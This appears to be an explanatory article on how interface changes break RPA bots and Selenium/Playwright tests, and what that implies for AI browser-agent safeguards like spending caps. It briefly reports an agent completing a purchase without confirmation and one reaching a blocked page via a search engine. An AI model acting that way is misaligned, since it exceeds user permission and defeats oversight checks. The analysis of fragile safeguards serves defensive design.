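# How interface changes break RPA bots and browser tests, and what that shows about AI agent safeguards

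## Scripts and safeguards that depend on a user interface

Many computer programs operate other programs through the user interface, using the same buttons, menus and forms that a person would. Software teams use end-to-end tests, which are scripts that drive a whole application through its interface and check the outcome. Offices use robotic process automation (RPA) bots to carry out tasks in existing applications, such as moving data between systems that have no other connection. Both kinds of program contain descriptions of the buttons and fields they need. When somebody redesigns the screen, those descriptions may no longer match it, and the script stops or does the wrong thing.

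Some safeguards for AI agents have recently come to depend on user interfaces too. An AI agent here is a large language model together with code that lets it act, for instance by clicking and typing in a web browser. Developers add checks to keep agents from spending money or sending messages against the user's wishes, and some of those checks read the page. An interface-dependent safeguard is a check on an agent's actions that uses page addresses, elements, labels or displayed values to decide whether to allow, block or ask. Because these safeguards rely on the same page features as tests and bots, decades of experience with scripts may show how they decay and what upkeep they need, though some of that experience may not carry over.

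### How a script finds a button

A web page reaches the browser as text in HTML, the markup language of the web. From this text the browser builds the Document Object Model, or DOM, which is a tree of elements. MDN's *Document Object Model (DOM)*, a reference page for web developers, describes it as a programming interface: the browser uses the tree to display the page, and programs can use it to read the page and change it. A checkout button might sit in HTML like this:

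```html
<form class="checkout">
  <span class="label">Order total</span>
  <span id="order-total">$42.00</span>
  <button id="place-order">Place order</button>
</form>
```

In the DOM, the form becomes a node whose three child elements are two spans (short stretches of text) and a button. The text "$42.00" is a child of the second span. A visitor sees the total and the words on the button, but not the two `id` attributes, which are names the page's developer chose.

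A script that places the order has to find the button and then act on it. In Python, with Selenium, an open-source tool that lets a program control a browser, the step looks like this:

```python
button = driver.find_element(By.ID, "place-order")
button.click()
```

The part in the first pair of brackets is a locator, an expression that identifies the interface element a script should use. It can be an ID, a CSS selector, an XPath or a visible label, among other things. CSS selectors and XPaths pick out an element by its attributes or its place in the tree. Selenium's documentation page *Locator strategies* lists eight traditional kinds of locator, and they differ a good deal in how well they survive a redesign. If nothing on the page matches, the search raises an error called NoSuchElementException, according to Selenium Python's guide *Locating Elements*. The script then ends unless its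 author has written code to handle that error.

The website's own code finds elements in much the same way. In MDN's examples, a page's JavaScript looks up a button by its ID and attaches an action to it. A developer who changes that ID can update the page's code at the same time, but people outside the company whose scripts use the old ID only find out afterwards.

### Tests and bots

The click above would be one step in an end-to-end test of a shop. The script would open the site, put an item in the basket, go to the checkout, click the button and check that a confirmation appears. Salesforce's *Run End-to-End Tests with the UI Test Automation Model (UTAM)* (2022) contrasts this kind of test with a unit test, which covers one component in isolation. An end-to-end test uses a real browser, moves across screens and closely mimics what a business user does. That realism is the reason for having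 such tests, but it also exposes them to changes in the interface. Because the steps run in order, a single missing button near the start can keep the script from reaching what it was meant to check.

Selenium was one of the earliest tools for automating browser tests. *A Survey on Web Testing* (Kertusha, Assres and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 214 papers published between 2014 and 2024 and found that Selenium was the most widely used tool. Puppeteer, Playwright and Cypress do a similar job. The survey cites estimates that testing accounts for almost half the cost of developing a web application, which explains why people want to automate it. It also stresses that these tools automate only the running of a test. A person still designs the test case, and so has usually chosen the locators in it.

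RPA bots grew out of screen scraping, an older method that recorded a user's exact mouse movements and replayed them. Laakmann, Ciftci and Janiesch (2025), in *A Nascent Taxonomy of Machine Learning in Intelligent Robotic Process Automation*, explain that RPA improved on this by working with interface elements as logical units instead of positions on the screen. A bot that looks for the button itself can still find it if it moves two centimetres to the left. The typical job is what they call a "swivel-chair process", in which somebody reads structured data from one application, applies a few rules and types the result into another. UiPath, Automation Anywhere and Microsoft Power Automate are well-known commercial RPA products.

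### Why organisations automate through the interface

The usual alternative is an application programming interface (API), a set of commands that a program's owner offers to other programs. A suitable API is generally the better choice, but often none exists, or connecting to it costs more than the work is worth.

van der Aalst, Bichler and Heinzl (2018), in *Robotic Process Automation*, illustrate this with two universities, Eindhoven and RWTH Aachen, between which van der Aalst had just moved. Each has separate systems for salaries, pensions, personnel, teaching, research and finance, and a large university hires hundreds of people a year. For every one of them, somebody must add or change records in all of those systems. SAP, which handles finance, and Moodle, which handles teaching, have no connection at all. Staff end up as the "glue" between them.

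Whether automation is worth its cost depends on how often each kind of case comes up. Typically about 20% of case types account for 80% of the cases, and these justify building a proper integration. The remaining 20% of cases are spread across the other 80% of case types and take much more time. Van der Aalst and his co-authors place RPA in the middle of this range, on work that is repetitive but not frequent enough to justify a conventional project, and leave the rarest cases to people. They call the approach "outside-in" because the existing systems stay as they are and a robot takes the place of the person at the keyboard. In the later abstract of *Process Mining and RPA*, van der Aalst calls RPA "the poor man's workflow management solution", cheap enough to use on routine work that nobody would otherwise have automated.

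Interface changes can also break bots for an organisational reason. Laakmann and colleagues note that staff can assemble a bot from flowcharts outside any dedicated IT project. That makes bots quick to introduce, but it may also mean that the people responsible for a bot work separately from those who decide how the application's interface will change.

All of this depends on the screens not changing, a condition that the literature on choosing tasks for RPA has given little weight. Wellmann, Stierle and colleagues (2020), in *A framework to evaluate the viability of robotic process automation for business process activities*, compared 21 articles on what makes a task suitable. Twenty named standardisation and 18 named frequency, but only four named stability, in which Wellmann and colleagues include the stability of user interfaces and of the systems behind them.

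### What the interface's owner owes

Companies can usually rearrange their screens whenever they like, because they design them for people, who can cope when a button moves or its wording changes. A company that publishes an API for other programmers, by contrast, has reason to keep the commands stable or give notice of a change.

Many companies adapt Salesforce's business software and then test it themselves. Salesforce's developer documentation warns that the HTML, CSS and DOM of its main interface "can change at any time" and are not a stable API, and that the company has never guaranteed backward compatibility for them. It acknowledges that customers value automated interface tests, but says they will have to keep maintaining any tests that access the internals of its components. On its developer blog, Salesforce (2026) describes spending days on a test script that runs well until the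 next release, when everything breaks. The post attributes most of the breakage to element IDs that the software regenerates.

Selenium's *Gmail, email and Facebook logins* gives similar advice from the scripts' side, recommending against driving such sites through the browser at all. It says that an API is unlikely to change, whereas web pages and HTML locators change often and force the tester to keep up. It adds that automated logins break these sites' terms of use and that the site may shut the account down. So a site's owner may forbid a script, as well as making no promise to its author.

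Tests have an advantage when the same company writes both the test and the application, because a developer who changes the checkout page can run the test before release. Salesforce's customers have lost part of that advantage because Salesforce decides when their screens change. Bots that work in bought software are in the same position. A safeguard for an agent that shops on the open web is probably worse off, since it may have to work on hundreds of sites whose owners don't know it exists.

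### A safeguard that reads the page

Agents that browse for their users include Perplexity's Comet, Claude in Chrome and the open-source framework Browser Use. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) describes how they perceive a page. Some receive text that software derives from the DOM and from the accessibility tree, a parallel description of the page for screen readers and similar aids. Others receive a screenshot, or both. With text, the code around the model numbers each element and the model answers with an action such as "click 1582". With a screenshot, the model names a point on the screen. Either way, the model works out which button it needs each time, so it has no stored locator to go out of date. *UFO²* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft-led design for agents on the Windows desktop, presents this as the advance over RPA, because the agent interprets the screen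 and adapts instead of following a fixed script.

Iqbal describes a test that shows why agents need checks. Researchers asked Comet to buy an Apple Watch from a fake Walmart shop, and in some runs it filled in the saved address and card details and completed the purchase within seconds, without asking for confirmation.

A safeguard for a browser agent can seldom rely on the agent's action alone and also needs information about what the agent is clicking. When an agent sends email through a dedicated tool, the tool call shows what the agent is doing, because the tool only sends email. A browser agent acts by clicking and typing, and the same click may fetch data, send data or place an order, depending on the page and the element. *SPIDES* (2026), a system for controlling how information flows through browser agents, therefore uses policies that take the target element into account.

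Take a rule that an agent may place an order only if the displayed total is at most 50 dollars. For the small checkout page above, a developer could write it as follows, where `dollars` turns the text "$42.00" into a number and `block_order` stops the purchase:

```python
total = driver.find_element(By.ID, "order-total").text
if dollars(total) > 50:
    block_order()
```

The first line finds an element as a browser test would, with the same kind of locator. The 50-dollar cap is a sound rule for as long as the user wants it, but whether the code enforces it depends on an ID that the shop controls.

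A safeguard might avoid this by checking something more stable than the page. Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) tried this in *ceLLMate*, with nearly the same rule as their running example. They consider rules about clicks too brittle, since a click at a given point on the screen can mean anything. A rule against visiting a site directly is also easy to get round, and in their trials an agent reached the same page through a search engine. Their browser extension therefore inspects the requests that the browser sends to the shop's server. A list for each site records which request means "place order", and they expect the site's developers to supply it. When the browser sends that request, a short function compares the order total with the cap and allows or denies it.

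The order request, however, does not contain the total. Meng and colleagues found that on Amazon the total appears only in the DOM of the checkout page. The extension therefore watches that page, reads the amount through a CSS selector and saves a copy, because the page is gone by the time the browser sends the order request. The selector in their example points to the fourth item of a list in the subtotals table. If Amazon added a line above the total, the fourth item would be a different amount. Meng and colleagues say that such selectors may need updating when the DOM changes. They recommend that sites mark the value with a permanent identifier, which would help wherever a site's developers agreed to do it. The design was meant to avoid relying on the interface, but it still relies on it for the one number that the rule is about.

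The main difference from the older scripts is that a safeguard may stop checking without anyone noticing, whereas a test that cannot find its element usually stops with an error. Bots are perhaps less likely than tests to stop this way. Zhang and colleagues write that even small updates, such as reordered buttons or relabelled menus, can "silently break" automation scripts, and van der Aalst and colleagues warned in 2018 that bots might start making wrong decisions after a change in their surroundings and go on doing so unnoticed for some time. Still, tests are meant to report failures, and somebody reads the results. If a bot enters nothing, or enters nonsense, a clerk may eventually notice the missing or wrong records. A spending cap has no visible output on an ordinary day. If the agent's orders all come to 20 or 30 dollars, the user cannot tell a working cap from one that lost track of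 the total last month.

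## How an interface change breaks a locator

After a developer changes a page, the same locator may still find the intended element (a match), find nothing (no match), or find a different element (a wrong match). No match usually stops the script with an error, but after a wrong match the script may continue with the wrong button or number. The outcome depends on which feature of the element the locator uses and what the developer changed.

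### What each kind of locator depends on

An ID locator depends on the element's `id` attribute, which should be unique on the page. It breaks when a developer renames the ID, even if only the capitalization changes. *Why Do Record/Replay Tests of Web Applications Break?* (Hammoudi, 2016) cites a case from PHPFusion, a system for managing websites. Between versions 7.00.06 and 7.00.07, its developers changed the ID of a text field from `user_name` to `AdminUsername`, and a test could no longer find the field. Some software generates IDs automatically. If an ID includes a number that goes up each time somebody submits the form, a locator can go out of date even though nobody has edited the page.

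A name locator finds an element by its `name` attribute, which the browser also uses to label a form field's value when sending it to the server. Changing the name usually means changing the server's code too, which may discourage casual edits, but names still change. *WATERFALL*, by Hammoudi, Rothermel and Stocco, works through the example of a login form whose user name field is renamed from `UsernameField` to `user`, so a step using the old name finds nothing. Several elements can also share a name. On the sample page in Selenium's *Web elements*, the radio buttons for "Male" and "Female" are both named `gender`, so a search by name alone returns whichever comes first.

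Developers use the `class` attribute mostly to apply styles, so a class locator is likely to break in a visual redesign. Several elements also often share a class. Selenium's sample page gives the class `information` to both the first-name and the last-name field, and the example code gets the first name because that field comes first. If a developer swapped the two fields, the same code would get the last name.

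An absolute XPath lists every step from the root of the DOM down to the element. For example, `/html/body/table/tr[3]/td[2]` means the second cell in the third row of a table. An absolute XPath depends on every ancestor of the element and, where the path contains a number, on how many siblings of the same type come first. Adding a container around the page's content breaks the path, and so does adding a row higher up in the table.

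A relative XPath starts from a landmark closer to the element, so changes outside that landmark don't affect it, but changes inside it still can. Leotta, Stocco and colleagues show this in *Using Multi-Locators to Increase the Robustness of Web Test Cases* with a small table of personal details. The locator `//*[@id="userInfo"]/tr[3]/td[2]` finds a mobile phone number in the third row. The next version of the page has a gender row before the phone number, so the locator finds "Male" instead. The absolute XPath also finds "Male". In the login form from Hammoudi and colleagues, a developer puts the fields inside an extra `div`, and `//form/input[3]` finds nothing because the fields are no longer directly under the form.

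XPath can also search by attribute or by text, so how easily an XPath locator breaks depends on the feature it uses. Testers often locate an element by position because it has no better feature to search for. In an earlier study of six Selenium test suites, Leotta and colleagues had to use XPath for about a third of the elements.

A text locator finds an element by the wording that visitors see, so rewording or translating the page breaks it, while changes to the underlying HTML often do not. *Visual Web Test Repair* (Stocco, Yandrapally and Mesbah, 2018) describes an upgrade of AddressBook, a web application for managing contacts, that changed the "Login" button from an `input` element to a `button` element. The button looked the same to visitors, but the test's XPath required an `input` and found nothing. According to Playwright's *Other locators*, the tool's text search treats the value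 of an input button as its text, so a search for "Login" would probably have worked in both versions. A text locator can also match data instead of a label. In the table of personal details, `//td[text()="123456789"]` still works after the new row is added, but only as long as the test uses that phone number.

Role locators identify an element roughly as a screen reader would present it, by its role (button, link, checkbox) and its accessible name. According to *Browser tests*, a programming tutorial, a button's accessible name comes from its text, an `aria-label` attribute or another element that labels it. Playwright's *Locators* recommends role locators to make tests resilient. A role locator still breaks when somebody changes the label. It also breaks if a developer replaces the button with a link or a plain `div` that reacts to clicks, because the page no longer contains a button of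 that name. The tutorial points out that a screen reader user probably can't find the button then either, so the broken test has uncovered a real fault.

Finally, some teams add an attribute only for their tests, often `data-testid`. It doesn't affect the page's appearance or wording, so nobody needs to change it in a redesign. A locator that uses it breaks when somebody rebuilds the component and leaves the attribute out, or copies it to a second element. AM Digital's *Playwright Test Automation Guidelines* tell testers to try roles, labels and text first and to fall back on test IDs, which the organisation's software engineers help to create. People who write bots and safeguards for other companies' software usually can't get this help from the page's developers.

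### One page, four edits

The differences are easier to see on a single page. This one has two buttons, each in its own row:

```html
<html>
  <body>
    <div id="checkout">
      <div><button>Apply coupon</button></div>
      <div><button id="place-order" name="order" class="buy-button"
                   data-testid="place-order">Place order</button></div>
    </div>
  </body>
</html>
```

A script has to find the "Place order" button. Suppose a developer makes one of four edits, starting from this original page each time:

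1. She renames the class `buy-button` to `btn-primary`.
2. She inserts a row with an "Add gift wrap" button between the two existing rows.
3. She changes the label "Place order" to "Buy now".
4. She adds a copy of the order button for phones, in a new row at the top. The copy has the same label and attributes except for the ID, and a style sheet hides it on wide screens.

The table shows what each locator finds in a wide browser window. The role locator is Playwright's. The others use Selenium's `find_element`, which returns the first match in the HTML.

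| Locator | Renamed class | Inserted row | New label | Copy for phones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID: `#place-order` | match | match | match | match |
| Name: `[name="order"]` | match | match | match | wrong match (hidden copy) |
| Class: `.buy-button` | no match | match | match | wrong match (hidden copy) |
| Absolute XPath: `/html/body/div/div[2]/button` | match | wrong match ("Add gift wrap") | match | wrong match ("Apply coupon") |
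| Relative XPath: `//*[@id="checkout"]/div[2]/button` | match | wrong match ("Add gift wrap") | match | wrong match ("Apply coupon") |
| Text: `//button[text()="Place order"]` | match | match | no match | wrong match (hidden copy) |
| Role and name: `getByRole('button', { name: 'Place order' })` | match | match | no match | match |
| Test attribute: `[data-testid="place-order"]` | match | match | match | wrong match (hidden copy) |

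Only the ID locator still works after all four edits, and it works because the developer left the ID off the copy. Renaming or regenerating the ID would have broken it. The two XPaths behave alike because all the edits fall inside the `checkout` container. If she had wrapped `checkout` in another container, only the absolute XPath would have failed.

Some wrong matches are more dangerous than others. If the script tries to click the hidden copy, Selenium raises an error, because a user couldn't click it either. But the XPaths match visible, working buttons, so after the second edit the script adds gift wrap to the order and the click raises no error.

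The result also depends on the tool. Playwright stops with an error when a locator for a click matches more than one element, so the name, class, text and test-attribute locators would stop at the fourth edit instead of selecting the hidden copy. Playwright's documentation gives a nearly identical example, a page with an invisible button followed by a visible one, where `button` raises the error and `button:visible` finds only the visible button. The role locator succeeds because Playwright leaves hidden elements out of role searches by default. This strictness doesn't help the two XPaths, because each matches only the wrong button.

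This table has eight wrong matches and three empty searches, partly because two of the four edits in the example add another button. In records of real software, empty searches outnumber wrong matches.

### What broke in 453 versions

The best-known record comes from Hammoudi's master's thesis, part of which appeared in a 2016 conference paper with Gregg Rothermel and Paolo Tonella. She studied eight open-source web applications, including Joomla, a widely used system for publishing websites. Each had at least 20 versions, 30,000 lines of code and 5,000 downloads. Almost none came with usable tests, so she made her own with Selenium IDE, which records a person's clicks and typing in the browser and replays them as a test. Her tests used every input field and clickable item at least once.

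She then ran each application's tests on its next version, noted why any of them broke, repaired them, added tests for new features and moved on to the version after that. By the last version each application had between 36 and 57 tests. She counted a breakage whenever a test stopped working because the application had changed. This leaves out test failures, in which a test exposes a bug.

Hammoudi's study had two stages, and the figures from the first also appear on their own. She built her categories from 722 breakages in 300 versions of five applications. She then checked them against 343 breakages in 153 versions of three more applications, and all 343 fitted. Together, the two stages covered 1,065 breakages in 453 versions.

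| Cause of the breakage | Breakages | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Locator: attribute no longer matches | 474 | 44.5% |
| Locator: place in the DOM tree has changed | 131 | 12.3% |
| Locator: number in a sequence has changed | 116 | 10.9% |
| Locator: text no longer matches | 63 | 5.9% |
| Input or expected value no longer valid | 162 | 15.2% |
| Pop-up box added or removed | 53 | 5.0% |
| Page reload added or removed | 38 | 3.6% |
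| User session longer or shorter | 28 | 2.6% |
| All causes | 1,065 | 100% |

Locators account for 784 of the breakages (73.6%). The most common problem among the rest was a drop-down list that no longer included the option the test was supposed to select (73 cases). In another 54 cases, the new version required an input, such as a form field, that the old one did not. A perfect locator would not have prevented either problem. The page-reload cases are mostly timing problems, which also occur when the application has not changed.

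The figure of 1,065 is a count of individual causes, so it is larger than the number of broken tests. In Hammoudi's example, the locator `//span[@name="pass-info"]/div/button[0]` has three breakages if a developer renames `pass-info`, removes the `div` and moves the button. A test that breaks again after its first repair also counts again.

Automatically generated IDs were probably the most frequent single cause of the 474 attribute breakages. The thesis prints a total of 56 for them, but its figures for the eight applications add up to 86, which is probably the right total because the application figures are consistent with the other totals. Each of the other eight attributes, which include hand-written IDs, names and classes, caused between 38 and 56 breakages.

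Attributes could be involved in most breakages just because most locators relied on them, even if they were the safest choice. Colyer makes this point in a blog post also titled *Why do Record/Replay Tests of Web Applications Break?*, noting that nobody knows how often the tests used each kind of locator. Colyer suspects that attributes are among the more robust. A fair comparison has to use different locators for the same elements. When Leotta and colleagues did this with two kinds of XPath, 67% of the absolute ones broke between two releases, compared with 49% of those that started from an ID where one was available.

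The label "locator" also covers breakages that don't come from a badly chosen locator. Hammoudi classifies each breakage by the part of the test that stopped working, which she calls the proximal cause. If a developer deletes a field or puts a new page in front of it, the locator finds nothing, so she classifies this as a locator breakage, even though the application's behaviour has changed and the test needs a step added or removed.

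She notes that Selenium IDE chooses locators in its own way, so another tool would probably give different proportions, and that different tests might have exposed different breakages. She also notes that these applications had hardly any tests, and that developers who have tests to maintain may change their pages more carefully. Her categories contain no role locators or dedicated test attributes, so the counts don't show how well those hold up. Even so, the taxonomy has lasted, and later repair research such as *An automated model-based approach to repair test suites of evolving web applications* still uses existing lists of breakage types.

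### Wrong matches and late failures

Hammoudi's categories explain why a locator broke, but they do not distinguish locators that found nothing from those that found a different element. Stocco and colleagues made that distinction while preparing to build a repair tool. In much the same way as Hammoudi's study, they carried existing Selenium tests for four open-source applications from release to release, covering 2,672 test cases over 86 releases. They focused on locator breakages and found 733. They also counted 94 test failures that exposed real bugs and 22 caused by outdated expected values, but left these out of their classification.

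In about 95% of these the locator found nothing. The results table shows that in 649 cases the element was still on the same page and the test only needed a new locator. In 33 cases the element had moved to a neighbouring page, and in 21 it had been removed. In these last two groups, 54 cases or about 7% of the total, no locator could have found the element on the original page.

The other cases were wrong matches, which Stocco and colleagues call mis-selections. They report 38 in the text, but their results table adds up to 30, so the share is either 5% or 4%. In one example, a test for AddressBook types a company name into the fifth input field on the page. In version 7.0.0 the fifth field is "Nickname" and "Company" has become the seventh, so the test enters the company as a nickname. The browser raises no error, since both fields accept any text.

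The share of breakages that were wrong matches varied between applications. In the table, wrong matches made up 12 of AddressBook's 50 breakages and 15 of Collabtive's 218, but only 3 of Claroline's 165 and none of PPMA's 300. One AddressBook test of the search function had seven wrong matches in a single upgrade. With so few cases, the average of 4% or 5% is a weak guide to other scripts. A script that finds most elements by position is probably more prone to wrong matches than one that uses labels or IDs.

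Stocco and colleagues also classified breakages by whether and when they stop the test. A direct breakage stops it at the step that needs repair. A propagated breakage stops it at a step after the one that needs repair. With a silent breakage, the test runs to the end and passes but no longer does what its author intended.

Whenever the locator found nothing, the breakage was direct. About a third of the wrong matches were propagated according to the text, or 12 of 30 according to the table. Propagated breakages are harder to repair because the error message points to the wrong place. Hammoudi's thesis gives the example of a form for registering a car on a university campus. The test selects "Male" as the third control in the form and leaves the name blank to check that the page shows a warning. If a developer removes the name field, "Female" becomes the third control and the test selects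 that instead. It then chooses a car, submits the form, and stops only when the warning fails to appear. If somebody deleted the step that waits for the warning, the test would pass again but still select the wrong gender.

Stocco and colleagues saw no silent breakages, but this is weak evidence that they are rare. The researchers describe noting breakages as they occurred during test runs, and a silent one gives no sign. They say a tester can detect one only by checking the test's actions by hand, for example by watching the screen. Whether a wrong match becomes visible depends on what the script does afterwards. An end-to-end test has later steps that may fail and usually a final check, while a spending cap that reads a single number has neither.

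## How often browser tests break and what repair costs

Hammoudi's counts and those of Stocco and colleagues are from one release to the next, which can be weeks or years apart, so they don't show how long a script is likely to keep working. Someone whose script depends on another company's website needs a monthly breakage rate and some idea of what each repair will cost. *Who's to Blame?* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring that rate. This is a different Zhang team from the one behind *UFO²*.

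### 120 tests on live websites

Zhang and colleagues took their tests from Mind2Web, a dataset of tasks that people carried out on 137 popular websites in mid-2023. Each recording includes a saved copy of every page and marks the element the person clicked or filled in. They wrote a tool that turned the recordings into Selenium tests. For each step, the tool used the first available locator from a list that roughly followed Selenium IDE's priority order, with the ID first and the absolute position last.

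They had to drop 17 sites. Some had shut down, and others detected the automation and required a CAPTCHA or a second login step, even though the researchers used a browser driver made to avoid detection. For each of the remaining 120 sites, they kept only the longest test. These tests averaged just under 20 lines of code and covered tasks such as booking a trip, filtering property listings or filling in a long form for a quote.

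In late 2024, all 120 tests failed when run on the live sites. The researchers repaired each test by hand, one failing step at a time, until it passed at least twice. When they reran the repaired tests about six months later, 22 passed and 98 (81.7%) failed.

The first result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the tool built the tests from saved pages. The tests had never run on the 2023 sites, and some would probably have failed on the first day. Zhang and colleagues give an example that requires no redesign, from the travel site Agoda, where a visitor picks an age for each child from a menu. After the script picks the first child's age, that menu's options can stay in the DOM for a moment. The script then looks for "7 years old" for the second child, finds the option in the first menu, and loses it when that menu disappears. In 66 of the 120 tests, they also attribute part of the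 trouble to Selenium itself, for instance because it didn't scroll an element fully into view.

In the second run, every test had worked on the same site a few months earlier, so a failure is much more likely to mean that the site had changed. The table lists the causes of failure in both runs. A failed test could be assigned several causes in the first run but only one in the second, so the columns are not directly comparable.

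| Cause | First run (120 failed tests) | Second run (98 failed tests) |
|---|---|---|
| Fragile or ambiguous locator | 99 | 24 |
| Incidental change to the interface | 69 | 50 |
| Test data out of date | 42 | 5 |
| Steps no longer match the site's workflow | 30 | 12 |
| Selenium could not locate the element properly | 29 | 0 |
| Selenium's waiting was inadequate | 26 | 1 |
| Script acted before the page had settled | 24 | 2 |
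| Selenium's scrolling failed | 17 | 0 |
| Trouble with several windows or tabs | 14 | 0 |
| The site's own pop-ups | 8 | 1 |
| Element inside nested shadow DOM (sealed-off parts of the page) | 7 | 1 |
| Duplicate elements in the DOM | 6 | 1 |
| Nested frames | 2 | 0 |
| Content from third parties, such as advertisements | 2 | 1 |

Most of the Selenium problems disappeared after the first repair, which fits the idea that they were there from the start. The two largest causes of failure in the second run, "incidental" changes and "fragile" locators, are hard to tell apart. An incidental change is a small alteration to the page, often a side effect of unrelated work, that breaks a test. A fragile locator is one that the test's author could have chosen better. In both cases the script usually can't find its element, and Zhang and colleagues choose the label based on whether they hold the site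 or the test responsible. Together the two causes account for 74 of the 98 failures, or about three quarters. Hammoudi also attributed about three quarters of her cases to locators, though she sorted them differently.

Better locators would not have prevented all of these. Zhang and colleagues report that the incidental changes often altered or removed element IDs, or changed `data-testid` attributes, which should stay the same in a redesign, but they give no figure.

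In another 17 failures the site's workflow had changed or the test's data had expired, so finding the right element would not have been enough. A language model later proposed working fixes for 81 of the 98 broken tests.

### A break rate per test and per element

The second run gives enough information for a rough rate. Suppose that each working test has the same chance of breaking in any month, however long it has already lasted. The share of tests still working after *t* months is then e^(−λt), where λ is the number of breaks per test per month. Zhang and colleagues found 22 of 120 tests working after six months, so:

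```
e^(−6λ) = 22/120 = 0.183
λ = −ln(0.183) / 6 ≈ 0.28 breaks per test per month
half-life = ln(2) / λ ≈ 2.5 months
```

On these figures, about a quarter of the working tests break each month, and half have broken after ten or eleven weeks. At that rate, fewer than one of the 120 tests would be expected to survive the year and a half between the recordings and the first run, and none did. This is weak evidence for the rate, though, because some of the tests never worked.

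With only 120 tests, the rate could be anywhere between about 0.22 and 0.35 by chance alone. The paper dates the two runs only to "late 2024" and "early 2025", so they may have been less than six months apart. If the gap was four months, the rate would be about 0.42. The estimate also assumes a constant rate, which can't be tested with only one measurement after the repair. Sites probably change in bursts, with a redesign followed by quiet months.

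The choice of tests matters more. Zhang and colleagues took the longest test for each site because long tests are more likely to break, so 0.28 breaks a month is too high for an ordinary test. They chose popular commercial sites, which probably change more often than an internal payroll system. They cite a study in which Feldt and colleagues put the typical half-life of test cases at 5 to 12 months. If those tests also failed at a constant rate, they would break 0.06 to 0.14 times a month, a fifth to a half of the rate here.

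A script that reads one element should last much longer than one that needs many. We can estimate the breakage rate for one element by dividing the test's rate by the number of elements it uses, but the paper doesn't give that number. The average Mind2Web task has 7.3 actions, but the tasks tested here are the longest ones, and their tests average just under 20 lines, a few of which open the site or start the test. Fifteen elements is a reasonable guess. If the elements break independently and at the same rate, and every failure comes from one of them, each element breaks at a rate of 0.28 / 15, or about 1.9% a month, which gives it a 20% chance of breaking within a year.

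The estimate changes with the guess, and also with whether it includes every failure or only the 74 in the two largest categories:

| Elements per test | All 98 failures | Only the 74 incidental changes and fragile locators |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.8% a month | 2.1% a month |
| 15 | 1.9% a month | 1.4% a month |
| 20 | 1.4% a month | 1.1% a month |

The true figure could be higher than any of these because elements on one page tend to change together. If a redesign alters six of the fifteen elements, the test fails only once, so the calculation counts one break instead of six. The figure could be lower for an element that a site rarely changes. I would treat 1.9% as a mid-range guess for a popular commercial site and the kind of locator that Selenium IDE records.

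### Repairs in open-source projects

Breaks can also be traced through a project's version history, because developers who maintain their tests usually edit a locator when it stops working. *ReproBreak* (Santos de Moura, Adamietz and colleagues, 2026) searched the histories of 359 open-source projects whose tests use Playwright or Cypress. It found 9,572 edits that replaced one locator with another, spread across 211 of the projects. The search missed locators that run over several lines, so the true number is higher.

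Developers sometimes replace locators that still work, so an edited locator was not necessarily a broken one. To identify the breaks, Santos de Moura and colleagues rebuilt the application as it stood at the commit and ran the test with the new locator. If it passed, they ran it again with the old locator and counted a break if it failed. Rebuilding old versions of an application is laborious, and they managed it for only four of the ten projects with the most locator changes. In those four they could check 580 changes, of which 449 (77%) were breaks.

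| Project | Changes checked | Breaks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| angular-slickgrid | 270 | 258 | 96% |
| Koenig | 155 | 93 | 60% |
| Open MCT | 88 | 48 | 55% |
| Playwright | 67 | 50 | 75% |
| Total | 580 | 449 | 77% |

More than half of the breaks come from angular-slickgrid, and without it the share falls from 77% to 62%, so the 77% figure may not hold for all 9,572 changes. The check also counts a change as harmless if the old locator finds the wrong element and the test still passes, so some of the 131 "non-breaking" changes may be undetected wrong matches. The dataset counts edits without relating them to time, so it gives no monthly rate.

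An older study, *Prevalence and Maintenance of Automated Functional Tests for Web Applications* (Christophe, Stevens and colleagues, 2014), does look at timing. It counted how many commits went by before one touched a Selenium file in eight open-source Java applications, each with at least 40 such files. The average was 11.23 commits, but a few very long gaps pull it up. The median was four, and three quarters of the gaps were nine commits or shorter. Santos de Moura and colleagues summarise this as locators causing up to 75% of test files to change every nine commits, but the original 75% is a share of gaps, and a gap ended when a commit touched any Selenium file for any reason.

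Christophe and colleagues also tracked individual files. Half of those that disappeared during the study had lasted less than 86 days, and three quarters had been modified at most three times. A file counted as gone when somebody deleted it or when an edit left less than 66% of its lines intact. These figures exclude the files still in use, about 80% of the total, but including them didn't change the number of modifications.

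Most of the edits that could be classified changed constants, such as IDs and expected texts, or assertions, which compare the page with what the test expects. Locator changes were much rarer. This seems to conflict with the studies of breakage, but the count covers every edit to a test file, not only repairs. The number of locator changes may also be too low, because the rule for detecting them, as described, looks for `@FindBy` and `findBy`, while Selenium's usual call is `findElement`.

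*Investigating the Adoption and Maintenance of Web GUI Testing* (Di Meglio, Starace and colleagues, 2026) repeated much of this on 472 projects from the dataset that ReproBreak later drew on. The projects' test files lasted a median of 372 days and were modified a median of three times. The researchers conclude that such tests are more durable than their reputation suggests, but note that few edits could also mean that the tests were neglected.

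These figures conflict less with the survival study than they seem to. At 0.28 breaks a month, a test that lasted 372 days would break three or four times, which is about the number of modifications reported in the survival study. The match is partly luck, because a file often holds several tests, many modifications are not repairs, and the survival study used unusually long tests. Still, both sets of figures could describe the same script, one that needs attention every few months and is edited three times in its life.

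Di Meglio and colleagues also counted changes to each kind of locator in the projects that used Selenium. IDs were deleted most often, with an average of about 15 deletions per project against 6 additions. The researchers suggest that developers were replacing IDs that had proved unstable. Colyer's objection to Hammoudi's counts applies here too, since IDs may be deleted most often simply because tests use so many of them. The difference between deletions and additions is more informative, because it shows a net loss of ID locators.

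### What a repair costs in hours

Leotta, Clerissi and colleagues (2013), in *Comparing the Maintainability of Selenium WebDriver Test Suites Employing Different Locators*, measured repair time, which commits don't show, at a small Italian software company. Its product, a web application for managing learning materials, had about 200 pages. The researchers wrote 25 tests for the part that handles users and permissions, and made four versions of the suite that differed only in their locators. One used IDs, which the development software had generated automatically, and one used absolute XPaths. The other two used link text for links and either IDs or absolute XPaths for everything else.

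When the next release came out, all 25 tests failed in all four versions. The release had changed only the layout and structure of the pages, so the test steps were still correct and only the locators needed repair. Two testers, working together at one computer, repaired one version a week so that they would forget the details of one before starting the next.

| Locators | Clock time | Person-hours | Lines changed |
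|---|---|---|---|
| ID | 43 minutes | 1.4 | 9 |
| ID and link text | 36 minutes | 1.2 | 8 |
| Absolute XPath | 183 minutes | 6.1 | 96 |
| Absolute XPath and link text | 135 minutes | 4.5 | 86 |

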